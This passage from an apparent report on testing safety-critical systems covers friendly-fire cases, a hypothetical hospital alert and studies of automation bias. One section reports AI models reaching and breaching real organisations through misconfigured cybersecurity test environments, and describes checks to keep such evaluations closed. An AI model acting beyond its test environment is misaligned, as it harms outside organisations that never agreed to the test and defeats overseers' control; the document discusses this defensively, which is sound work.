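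A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than the theory predicted. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carrier crews trained constantly. Several people listened to the same radio circuit so that they could catch each other's mistakes, and in busy moments decisions passed from senior officers to whoever knew most. Even a junior sailor could halt a landing. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations and concluded that an organisation could combine central command with local judgement after all.

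Neither side has proved its case. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because a supporter can always say that a safe system simply hasn't had its accident yet. The Berkeley group picked organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show that the practices caused the records. They also observed the carriers in peacetime, and a captain could suspend flying when conditions were bad, which loosens the coupling. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near misses with American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted better.

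Both theories are useful for planning tests. If Perrow is right, testers will never find every dangerous combination, so they should also ask for slack and a quick way to stop. If the Berkeley group is right, a crew's practice in working together helps keep the system safe, so a test without the crew omits a safeguard.

### The cruiser Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. The second missile passed just behind its target. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out, so more is publicly known about the causes than about the remedies.

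Two systems should have shown the cruiser's crew that the jets were friendly. Link 16 is a radio network over which ships and aircraft share positions and other data. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends out a coded signal, and equipment on friendly aircraft replies automatically. Both had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 kept dropping out, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF faults were intermittent. The display might show old returns, leave out replies in one of the coded modes, or fail to match the IFF returns with the radar picture that ships share. Air Force Times reports that the strike group (the carrier and the ships that sail with it) left these faults essentially unaddressed. Intermittent faults are easy to put off because the equipment repeatedly seems to recover.

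The ships also had little practice together. A shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. One strike group official complained that in two days they never had the chance to discover that something did not work and try something else.

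The carrier launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen at about 5 p.m. universal time. The cruiser Gettysburg commanded the group's air defence but had not helped plan the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. Link 16 went down at about six and came back just after nine. The Houthis responded sooner than the crews expected, and more of the strike aircraft got new orders to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors about it.

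The jets turned for home while the watch was changing in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks aircraft and directs the ship's missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce its radar coverage, and the group's radar plane was also having radar trouble. People on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. When the F/A-18s appeared on the screens as unknown contacts, the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

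The cruiser fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. Someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had identified as a missile. The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing.

Perrow's terms fit much of this incident. Landing a helicopter is normally unrelated to telling friend from enemy, but on this ship it removed some of the radar coverage. The IFF faults, the trouble with Link 16, the watch change, the landing and the airborne radar fault could each be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. Testing each of the five conditions alone covers five of them. The coupling was also tight, since the second missile followed the first by about a minute and the strike group took several times as long to react.

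The investigators nevertheless called the accident preventable. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they found sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it, and that the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Above all, they found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crewmates stepping in when they see a mistake. The Berkeley group had admired something very similar on carriers, but it is hard to expect from people who have spent seven of the last 45 days together. It is also easier to see in hindsight that the information was sufficient than it was for any one person at the time. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk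 that had built up in the strike group.

Accounts of the accident differ in how much they say about equipment. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, missing backup and weak cohesion, but no technical fault. Someone who read only that summary would retrain the crews and leave any equipment fault in place. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, though it also reports the IFF malfunction. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators blamed the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which implies that the technology was sometimes wrong. Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy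 had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

These systems were conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote, and nothing in these accounts points to machine learning. The lessons about connections still apply to learned models, because a laboratory link can drop out, and a new shift can start without knowing about it, whatever software is at the other end. A learned model can also make such a failure harder to notice. The ship's system marked the jets as unknown, but a model that receives old or missing data may still produce an ordinary-looking score. Testers therefore have to delay or cut off the data deliberately and check how the model responds.

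### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Gettysburg accident repeated much of what had gone wrong in Iraq 21 years earlier, when US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that IFF had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the panel was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. It also found that people tended to assume that air defence systems shared their data, when the systems lacked the links and the means of matching one system's tracks with another's. The Register (2004) reported a British finding that the Tornado's own IFF had failed and that the Patriot crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

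The Army had known for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army did not use these test results in its training or procedures. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers.) The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors and never tested whether they could. The operators had less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado, and their training had taught them to trust the system. When the Army later tested new software meant to address the problems, dropped tracks and lost connections were still far too common.

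The second shootdown also involved an unclear mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley calls hindsight bias. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so he has some stake in having been right, but the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, also criticised the largely automatic way of operating.

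Small error rates were dangerous for Patriot because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, just as they are for the hospital alert because deterioration is rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine enemy missiles. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, but those shootdowns were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%.

### Test environments that were not closed

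Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed evaluations in which their AI models had reached real organisations through misconfigured test environments. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cases went back to April. The company disclosed them on July 30, three to four months after the first one.

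Whoever runs such an evaluation assumes that nothing the model does can leave the test environment. This assumption makes it reasonable to let the model attempt things that would be harmful elsewhere. Organisations outside the environment have not agreed to the test and have no reason to expect it. If one company supplies the model and another builds the environment, each can easily assume that the other has checked that the environment is closed, just as the hospital's two suppliers each assume that a lost message is the other's problem. Earlier evaluations without trouble are weak evidence that the environment is closed, because a less capable model may never find an open connection. The mistake can then stay hidden until a stronger model runs in the same environment.

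Testers have to check for outside connections both before and during the run. Before the run, someone who did not build the environment tries to connect from inside it to a harmless outside address that the testers own. If the attempt succeeds, the evaluation does not start. During the run, a separate system records all outgoing traffic, and a single unexpected connection ends the test.

### Checking each interface

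For each connection, the two suppliers and the hospital can write down what one side sends and what the other expects: the unit, the patient's identity, the time of the measurement, how old a result can be and still count, and what it means if nothing arrives. The records system should reject a creatinine value as low as 3 micromoles per litre, which would catch the mix-up of units.

The hospital already sends a test message every five minutes, but this shows only that the systems are connected. Testers can check more by having the laboratory enter dangerous results for a made-up patient and seeing whether the right nurse's phone rings.

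They also need to know whether the different screens agree. *Navy Interoperability* describes how CNA, a research organisation that works with the US Navy, measures this. During an exercise, CNA's analysts record what each crew's display shows. They compare the recordings with each other and with the aircraft's own GPS positions, then trace any disagreement through the logged messages to the equipment that caused it. The analysts also sit next to the commanders, sometimes wearing headsets, to learn what people think they are seeing, which the recordings do not capture. CNA is describing its own work and gives no count of accidents prevented, but the method can find errors that no crew could notice alone, since each crew normally sees only its own screen.

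The hospital could take 200 blood results and compare what the laboratory, the records, the alert and the nurse's screen each show at the same moment. Even if all 200 agree, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. If the laboratory sends 200,000 results a year, as many as 3,000 of them could disagree between systems. The comparison therefore has to continue after release, and a computer should do most of it.

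### Taking data away on purpose

Next, the testers remove or delay data and measure what happens. They can do this safely by replaying last year's records through a copy of the alert. Suppose they get these results:

| Data missing | Patients flagged, of 1,000 who deteriorate |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| Blood results | 680 |
| Medicines | 740 |
| Blood results and medicines | 540 |

In the replay, the alert flags 540 patients when both the blood results and the medicines are missing. That is 80 fewer than the 620 expected from adding the separate losses, which are 120 patients without the blood results and 60 without the medicines. Each kind of data can partly stand in for the other, so a test that removes only one makes its loss look mild. The difference matters because staff without any alert find 600 patients, which is fewer than 620 but more than 540. If nurses take silence to mean that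 a patient is well, a ward whose alert has lost both kinds of data does worse than a ward with no alert.

The same figures show the effect of leaving a fault unfixed. In three weeks, about 58 patients deteriorate. The alert flags 46 of them when it has blood results and 39 when it doesn't. Without blood results, seven more patients depend on a nurse noticing them, and nurses have no reason to look harder if the screen looks normal.

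After the replay, the testers introduce faults into the connected systems, first on copies and then on a ward with extra staff standing by.

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Blood results stop for four hours | Every screen on the ward shows it within five minutes, and nurses start extra rounds |
| The delayed results arrive in the wrong order | The alert uses the most recent measurement |
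| An alert goes to a nurse who has gone home | The nurse in charge has it within ten minutes |
| A trainer leaves the training setting on | The screen shows that no alerts are going out |

### Exercises with the people who will do the work

Some mismatches are between a procedure and the staff who have to carry it out. The hospital wants every deteriorating patient reviewed within 30 minutes, but its plan for a broken laboratory link is hourly rounds, which can leave a patient waiting for an hour. Half-hourly rounds could fix this, but they may need more nursing time than the ward has. If a ward has 28 patients and four nurses at night, and each check takes five minutes, one round an hour takes 140 of the 240 minutes of nursing time available, and two rounds would take 280. The hospital could call in more staff, or check the patients most at risk every half hour and accept a longer wait for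 the others. It could work this out on paper, but an exercise would also show whether five minutes per patient is realistic at three in the morning.

Two days were not enough for the Truman's strike group because the crews only had time to work through a list. An exercise needs enough time for something to go wrong, for people to try another way and for a second attempt. It should also cover difficult conditions, which for the hospital means a night shift with an agency nurse, a fault that starts 20 minutes before handover, and laboratory staff on the phone who don't know what the testers have planned.

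The people in the exercise must also be ready for it. Hawley reports that before the later Patriot test, the soldiers completed their training events without reaching the intended standard, and he warned that this undermined the results. If nurses fail an exercise before they have learned the alert, the hospital cannot tell whether the training or the design is at fault. Observers should record what each person did and when, as well as using questionnaires, because people who are new to a system do not know what they have failed to notice.

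### Showing what is degraded, and stopping

The new watch on Gettysburg needed to see that IFF was unreliable. Because the faults came and went, a warning light that went out whenever the signal returned would not have been enough. The warning should stay until someone has found the cause and confirmed the repair, and the outgoing shift should read it aloud to the incoming one. It should also explain how the fault affects the reader's work. A nurse can act more easily on "No blood results since 2 p.m.: the alert will miss more patients" than on "Laboratory interface error". Staff would ignore such warnings, as they do false alarms, if there were too many, so the display should leave out faults that do not affect care.

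The hospital should switch the alert off when missing data degrade it too much, and can set that limit from its own tests. With only the blood results missing, the alert still flags 680 patients, so it can run with a warning and extra rounds. If data on medicines are missing as well, it flags fewer than the 600 patients that staff find unaided, so the ward switches it off. The rule has to consider faults together, because two that are tolerable separately may not be tolerable at once. It also needs a time limit, because otherwise a temporary warning can last for weeks and the staff will get used to it.

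The hospital should write the rule in advance and time staff as they rehearse it. A cease-fire order that takes five minutes cannot prevent a second missile launch one minute after the first. On the ward, the alert has to be off and the extra rounds under way before a patient has waited 30 minutes. Restarting a system needs as much care as stopping it. In the second Patriot shootdown, putting the system on standby was sensible, but a single ambiguous word undid that precaution. The hospital should turn the alert back on only when a named person has checked the connections and told the ward that alerts are live.

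Stopping a system can also do harm, and how much depends on what replaces it. Hawley writes that after the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission first, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm because no more missiles came. Patients will still deteriorate while the hospital's alert is off, so before it adopts the rule, the hospital has to test the ward without the alert as carefully as it tests the alert.

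## Measuring whether operators' trust matches performance

The extent to which nurses rely on the alert affects how many of the hospital's deteriorating patients get help in time. The hospital can ask nurses how much they trust the alert or measure how they respond to it. Asking is easier, but the answers predict behaviour poorly.

### What trust is based on

Lee and See, who separated trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour, also identified three things that operators base their trust on. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has met the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A nurse might have seen that three in ten of a system's alerts are right (performance), know that the software uses blood results and so doubt its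 alerts when those results are late (process), and know that the vendor designed it for adult wards (purpose).

People also infer one basis for trust from another. A nurse who has seen only the software's good record will guess that its method is sound, but she cannot tell which patients the record does not cover. Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust is fragile when it has a single basis and more stable when it has several. They also cite a study of operators adapting to new technology, who based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on faith. Nobody can read the rules of a learned model, so its operators can easily go from trial and error to faith without much understanding.

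Trust can also be more or less specific. It has high functional specificity if it differs between a system's functions and modes, and high temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. Specificity matters for the hospital because an alert is right about 30% of the time, while the absence of an alert is right about 99% of the time. A nurse can distrust the alerts and still depend heavily on their absence, and a single score for "trust in the alert" would mix the two.

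### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared what aviators said about automation with how they used it. Seventeen military aviators each completed four simulator trials in which they did several flying tasks at once. They could hand four of the tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. One questionnaire measured their general inclination to trust technology, and another, given after each trial, measured their trust in this automation.

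In a study of 17 aviators, those who were more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the automation. Neither measure of trust predicted how much they used it, but the task and their workload did. They switched automation on more often for tasks that kept changing, such as tracking, and were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when they were busy. A study this small could have missed a moderate link between trust and use, but Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the wider literature and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low.

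Lee and See's account explains much of this, because operators' workload and confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Some people also answer questions about a system they cannot identify. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer, surveyed controllers in several countries for her doctorate. She wrote on allAfrica in 2026 that her participants did not trust AI to do their work, and that none knew how their operations already used it.

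A personality questionnaire can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. They suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust, as some research on trust between people also indicates.

Questionnaires still help to explain why operators behave as they do. If the hospital's records show that nurses ignore alerts, the nurses can say whether they doubt the alerts, have no time to respond or can't hear the phone, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

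### Two measures of reliance

Operators can rely on a system too much or too little, so the hospital needs to measure two rates. The rate of accepting wrong advice is the share of the system's wrong advice that operators followed. The rate of rejecting right advice is the share of its right advice that they went against. For both rates, the absence of an alert counts as advice that the patient does not need a review.

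Suppose nurses judge 200 past cases whose outcomes the hospital knows. For each case, they see the patient's record and whether the alert fired, then decide whether they would have reviewed the patient.

| What the alert did | Nurse reviews | Nurse does not review | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired, and the patient was deteriorating (right) | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| Fired, and the patient was stable (wrong) | 8 | 12 | 20 |
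| Stayed silent, and the patient was stable (right) | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Stayed silent, and the patient was deteriorating (wrong) | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The advice is wrong in 40 cases. Nurses follow it in 22 of them (55%), reviewing 8 stable patients and not reviewing 14 deteriorating ones. The advice is right in 160 cases, and nurses go against it in 27 of them (about 17%).

Nurses respond differently to alerts and to silence, which the totals don't show. They accept 40% of the false alerts but 70% of the wrong silences, and they reject 35% of the correct alerts but only 6% of the correct silences. They rely on the alert too little when it fires and too much when it doesn't. A campaign to raise trust in the alert would therefore make them accept even more wrong silences, and a campaign to lower trust would make them reject even more correct alerts.

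Some of the 14 patients might have gone without a review anyway, since nurses without the alert miss 40% of those who deteriorate. To measure the alert's own influence, the hospital should ask other nurses to judge the same cases without it. If they miss 8 of the 20 patients, the alert's silence accounts for about 6 of the 14 missed reviews. With only 20 cases, a measured rate of 70% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

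Acceptance rates can also miss part of the AI's influence, because they cover only the options it named. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who saw AI advice on simulated patients with clinicians who saw none. Because advice about one treatment can shift the choice of another, the study counted the treatments the AI mentioned separately from neighbouring options and all others.

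### How reliance changes the number of patients found

The hospital can now estimate how nurses' habits affect the year's 1,000 deteriorating patients. Let $a$ be the share of alerts that nurses act on, and $d$ the share of the remaining deteriorating patients that they find themselves. The alert flags 80% of those who deteriorate, so

$$\text{patients found} = 1000 \times [\,0.8a + (1 - 0.8a)\,d\,]$$

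| Nurses' behaviour | Found through alerts | Found by nurses themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert, as watchful as before ($d$ = 60%) | 800 | 120 of 200 | 920 |
| Act on every alert, own detection rate halves ($d$ = 30%) | 800 | 60 of 200 | 860 |
| Act on half the alerts, own detection rate halves | 400 | 180 of 600 | 580 |
| Have no alert | 0 | 600 of 1,000 | 600 |

In the third row, the hospital does worse with the software than without it, even though the same software could have raised the total to 920. The exercise with 200 cases gives the same total as that row. Nurses in the exercise reviewed 65% of the deteriorating patients who had an alert and 30% of those who didn't. On the ward, that would be 520 and 60 patients, or 580 in all.

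The formula assumes that nurses are as likely to spot a patient whom the alert misses, or whose alert they ignore, as any other deteriorating patient. This is probably too optimistic for the missed patients, because nurses and software look at many of the same readings, and a patient whose readings stay normal is hard for both to detect. If watchful nurses find only 20% of the patients the alert misses, the total in the first row falls from 920 to 840. The exercise does not rely on this assumption, because it measured both groups of patients directly, but its cases have to resemble those on the ward.

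If nurses' own detection rate has halved, they must act on at least 54% of alerts to match the 600 patients found without the software. If they stay as watchful as before, the total cannot fall below 600 on these assumptions, even if they ignore every alert. Their rounds therefore protect patients when the alert is unreliable, and also when a good alert misses someone.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

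Researchers cannot ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so they use written cases or old scans. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

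Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss was about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

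An older experiment with 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI support. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

The most striking drops in accuracy come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk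 Estimates* reports a simulation with radiology residents in which wrong estimates reduced correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. The least experienced again had the largest drop.

Experience may also make people too reluctant to rely on advice. Medical Economics describes this tendency, called algorithm aversion, in which people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Roughly 75% of studies found it, and the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. A senior doctor may therefore accept less wrong advice than a junior one but reject more right advice. An experiment that includes only wrong advice would not measure how often doctors reject right advice.

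Wrong advice may do similar damage when it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. A hospital that replaces the software with a telephone line to a specialist would still need to know how often nurses accept a wrong answer.

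Errors are far more common in these experiments than in a good product. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that used the model's own errors instead of planted ones. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. By the researchers' strict definition, readers adopted the error and did harm in 12 of those 120, a much smaller share than the mammography results would suggest. Planted errors may be unusually convincing, or pathologists may have found this model's errors easy to spot. Either way, a hospital should not assume that an acceptance rate measured on another product applies to its own.

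A lack of influence also doesn't prove that reliance is good. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether specialists in a real clinic were copying a chatbot's assessments. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost impossible to tell apart from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying blindly, but their notes would also have looked the same if they had ignored good suggestions.

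### When people and AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g$ = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people ($g$ = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46).

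Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same screen design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than people or the AI managed separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI.

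The two measures of reliance show why a better AI is hard to improve on. In a yes-or-no decision, people gain a correct answer each time they reject wrong advice and lose one each time they reject right advice. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and people accept a share $w$ of its wrong advice and reject a share $r$ of its right advice, the combination beats the AI alone only if

$$(1-p)(1-w) > p\,r$$

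In the hospital's exercise, nurses corrected 18 of the alert's wrong answers but rejected 27 of its right ones, so they were right in 151 of the 200 cases, compared with 160 for the alert alone. If the alert had been right in 190 cases and nurses had still caught 45% of its errors, they would have corrected only four or five. Rejecting more than about 2.4% of its right answers would then have made them less accurate than the alert alone.

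This calculation treats a needless review and a missed patient as equally bad, which no hospital would accept. The alert also cannot examine patients, so "AI alone" is not always an option. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that the useful comparison is with people alone where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, people with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.35). The automated method could have introduced errors, since the researchers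 themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, but two analyses of largely separate studies have now found the same pattern.

### How air traffic controllers judge colleagues, institutions and tools

Few experiments last long enough for people to learn where a tool goes wrong, but air traffic controllers have had years to do so. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and talked with 12 controllers for about an hour each. Some of the controllers' tools predict whether aircraft will come too close. One controller said at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another said 90% of what a tool does is "spot on", and described being more careful in situations where it had been misleading before.

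Procter and Rouncefield call these regions of higher and lower trust "trust contours". In Lee and See's terms, the controllers' trust has high resolution and high specificity. The controllers do not need a perfect tool, because they know roughly where it is weak and have other ways of working in those areas. They learn this from experience and from each other. Different groups of controllers use the same tool differently.

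*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, describes how controllers judge colleagues and tools. A controller who knows a colleague's style well may leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that get aircraft through faster. With a newcomer, the same controller spells out intentions and works more formally. The two can still work together because both trust the institution that trains controllers and validates them for a particular sector of airspace. Controllers judge tools by known problem cases, their understanding of how the tool works and comparisons with other tools. They are also trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision.

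This would be hard to copy on a hospital ward. A controller can usually see within minutes whether two aircraft were on course to conflict, but a nurse may have gone home before a patient deteriorates and never learn that the alert she dismissed was right. Her sense of when to trust the alert therefore stays vague. The hospital could send each ward a short monthly list of correct alerts that nobody acted on and patients who deteriorated without an alert. Agency nurses would need the list most because they have no history with the alert or the ward.

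The field studies show how controllers judge their tools, but not how accurate those judgments are. Procter and Rouncefield did not count the right warnings that controllers dismissed or the wrong ones they followed. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership with the air traffic company NATS that is developing AI agents to control aircraft. Hendrikse's survey is less reassuring. It reports complacency, overreliance and workarounds that led to incidents such as aircraft flying too close together. Both accounts can be true, since a controller may know one tool's weaknesses well and depend too much on another.

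### Remedies and the evidence for them

Many designers try to correct reliance by showing the reasons for the system's advice, but the evidence that this works is mixed at best. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone in experiments with explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call the finding exploratory. Tests with wrong advice are less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations it was 63.9%, not a significant improvement. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning also failed to reduce the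 effect of biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

An explanation helps only if the operator can check it against something else. A nurse can check "Kidney function has worsened since yesterday" against a blood result, but a coloured patch on a scan may show only which part of the image influenced the software's output. In 70% of the cases where the hospital's alert should have fired but did not, nurses accepted its silence. Explanations would not help with this, the hospital's largest problem, because the alert gives no explanation when it does not fire.

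One recent trial gives better support for showing users how likely the advice is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, both derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. The traffic lights also reflected other models' assessments, not the model's confidence in its own answer. Displaying confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis.

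A rating is useful if it separates right advice from wrong. Suppose the alert rates 1,000 of its 2,700 yearly warnings "high" and the other 1,700 "low", and that 600 of the high warnings and 200 of the low ones are right. If nurses act on all the high warnings and find 30% of the other 400 deteriorating patients, they will find 720 in all. This is 140 more than if they acted on a random half of the warnings, and they respond to 350 fewer warnings.

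Hiding the low warnings would be dangerous because 200 of the patients they flag are deteriorating. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which some clinicians saw every AI prediction and others had some predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. A hospital that hides doubtful warnings should therefore show "no reliable prediction" in their place and test whether nurses treat that message as a reason to check the patient.

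Asking operators to decide before they see the advice should keep their judgement independent. It also makes reliance easier to measure, because evaluators can see from the record which decisions the advice changed. But in a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, and neither order was clearly better than the AI alone. Committing to an answer first may also lead people to defend it against good advice. On the ward, nurses could record their own judgement at the four-hourly check before the software's score appears, but an urgent alert should not wait for this.

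Of all the remedies, training has the largest gap between how often people recommend it and how well they have tested it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that AI support may bring larger benefits when doctors are also trained in AI. The controllers' practice also suggests that training helps. But the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training. That trial had no untrained group, so it shows only that their training was not enough. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 of its physicians had training.

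Examples of the mistakes this system makes are probably more useful than general warnings that AI makes mistakes. The hospital can use cases from the 200 patients missed each year. If many of them had few recent blood tests, nurses can learn to check such patients whatever the screen shows, and can practise on past cases in which the system gave no alert. The examples need replacing after an update, which may change the errors. They should come early in the training. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row to win their confidence before the errors began, and a vendor's demonstration that includes only successes could have the same effect on nurses.

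## Testing with operators and releasing in stages

The exercise with 200 past cases measured how nurses rely on the alert when they have one patient's record to review and nothing else to do. On a ward they have seven patients, phone calls to answer and software that may stop working. Before the alert influences anyone's care, the hospital has to test nurses and software together under those conditions and count how many deteriorating patients they find in time.

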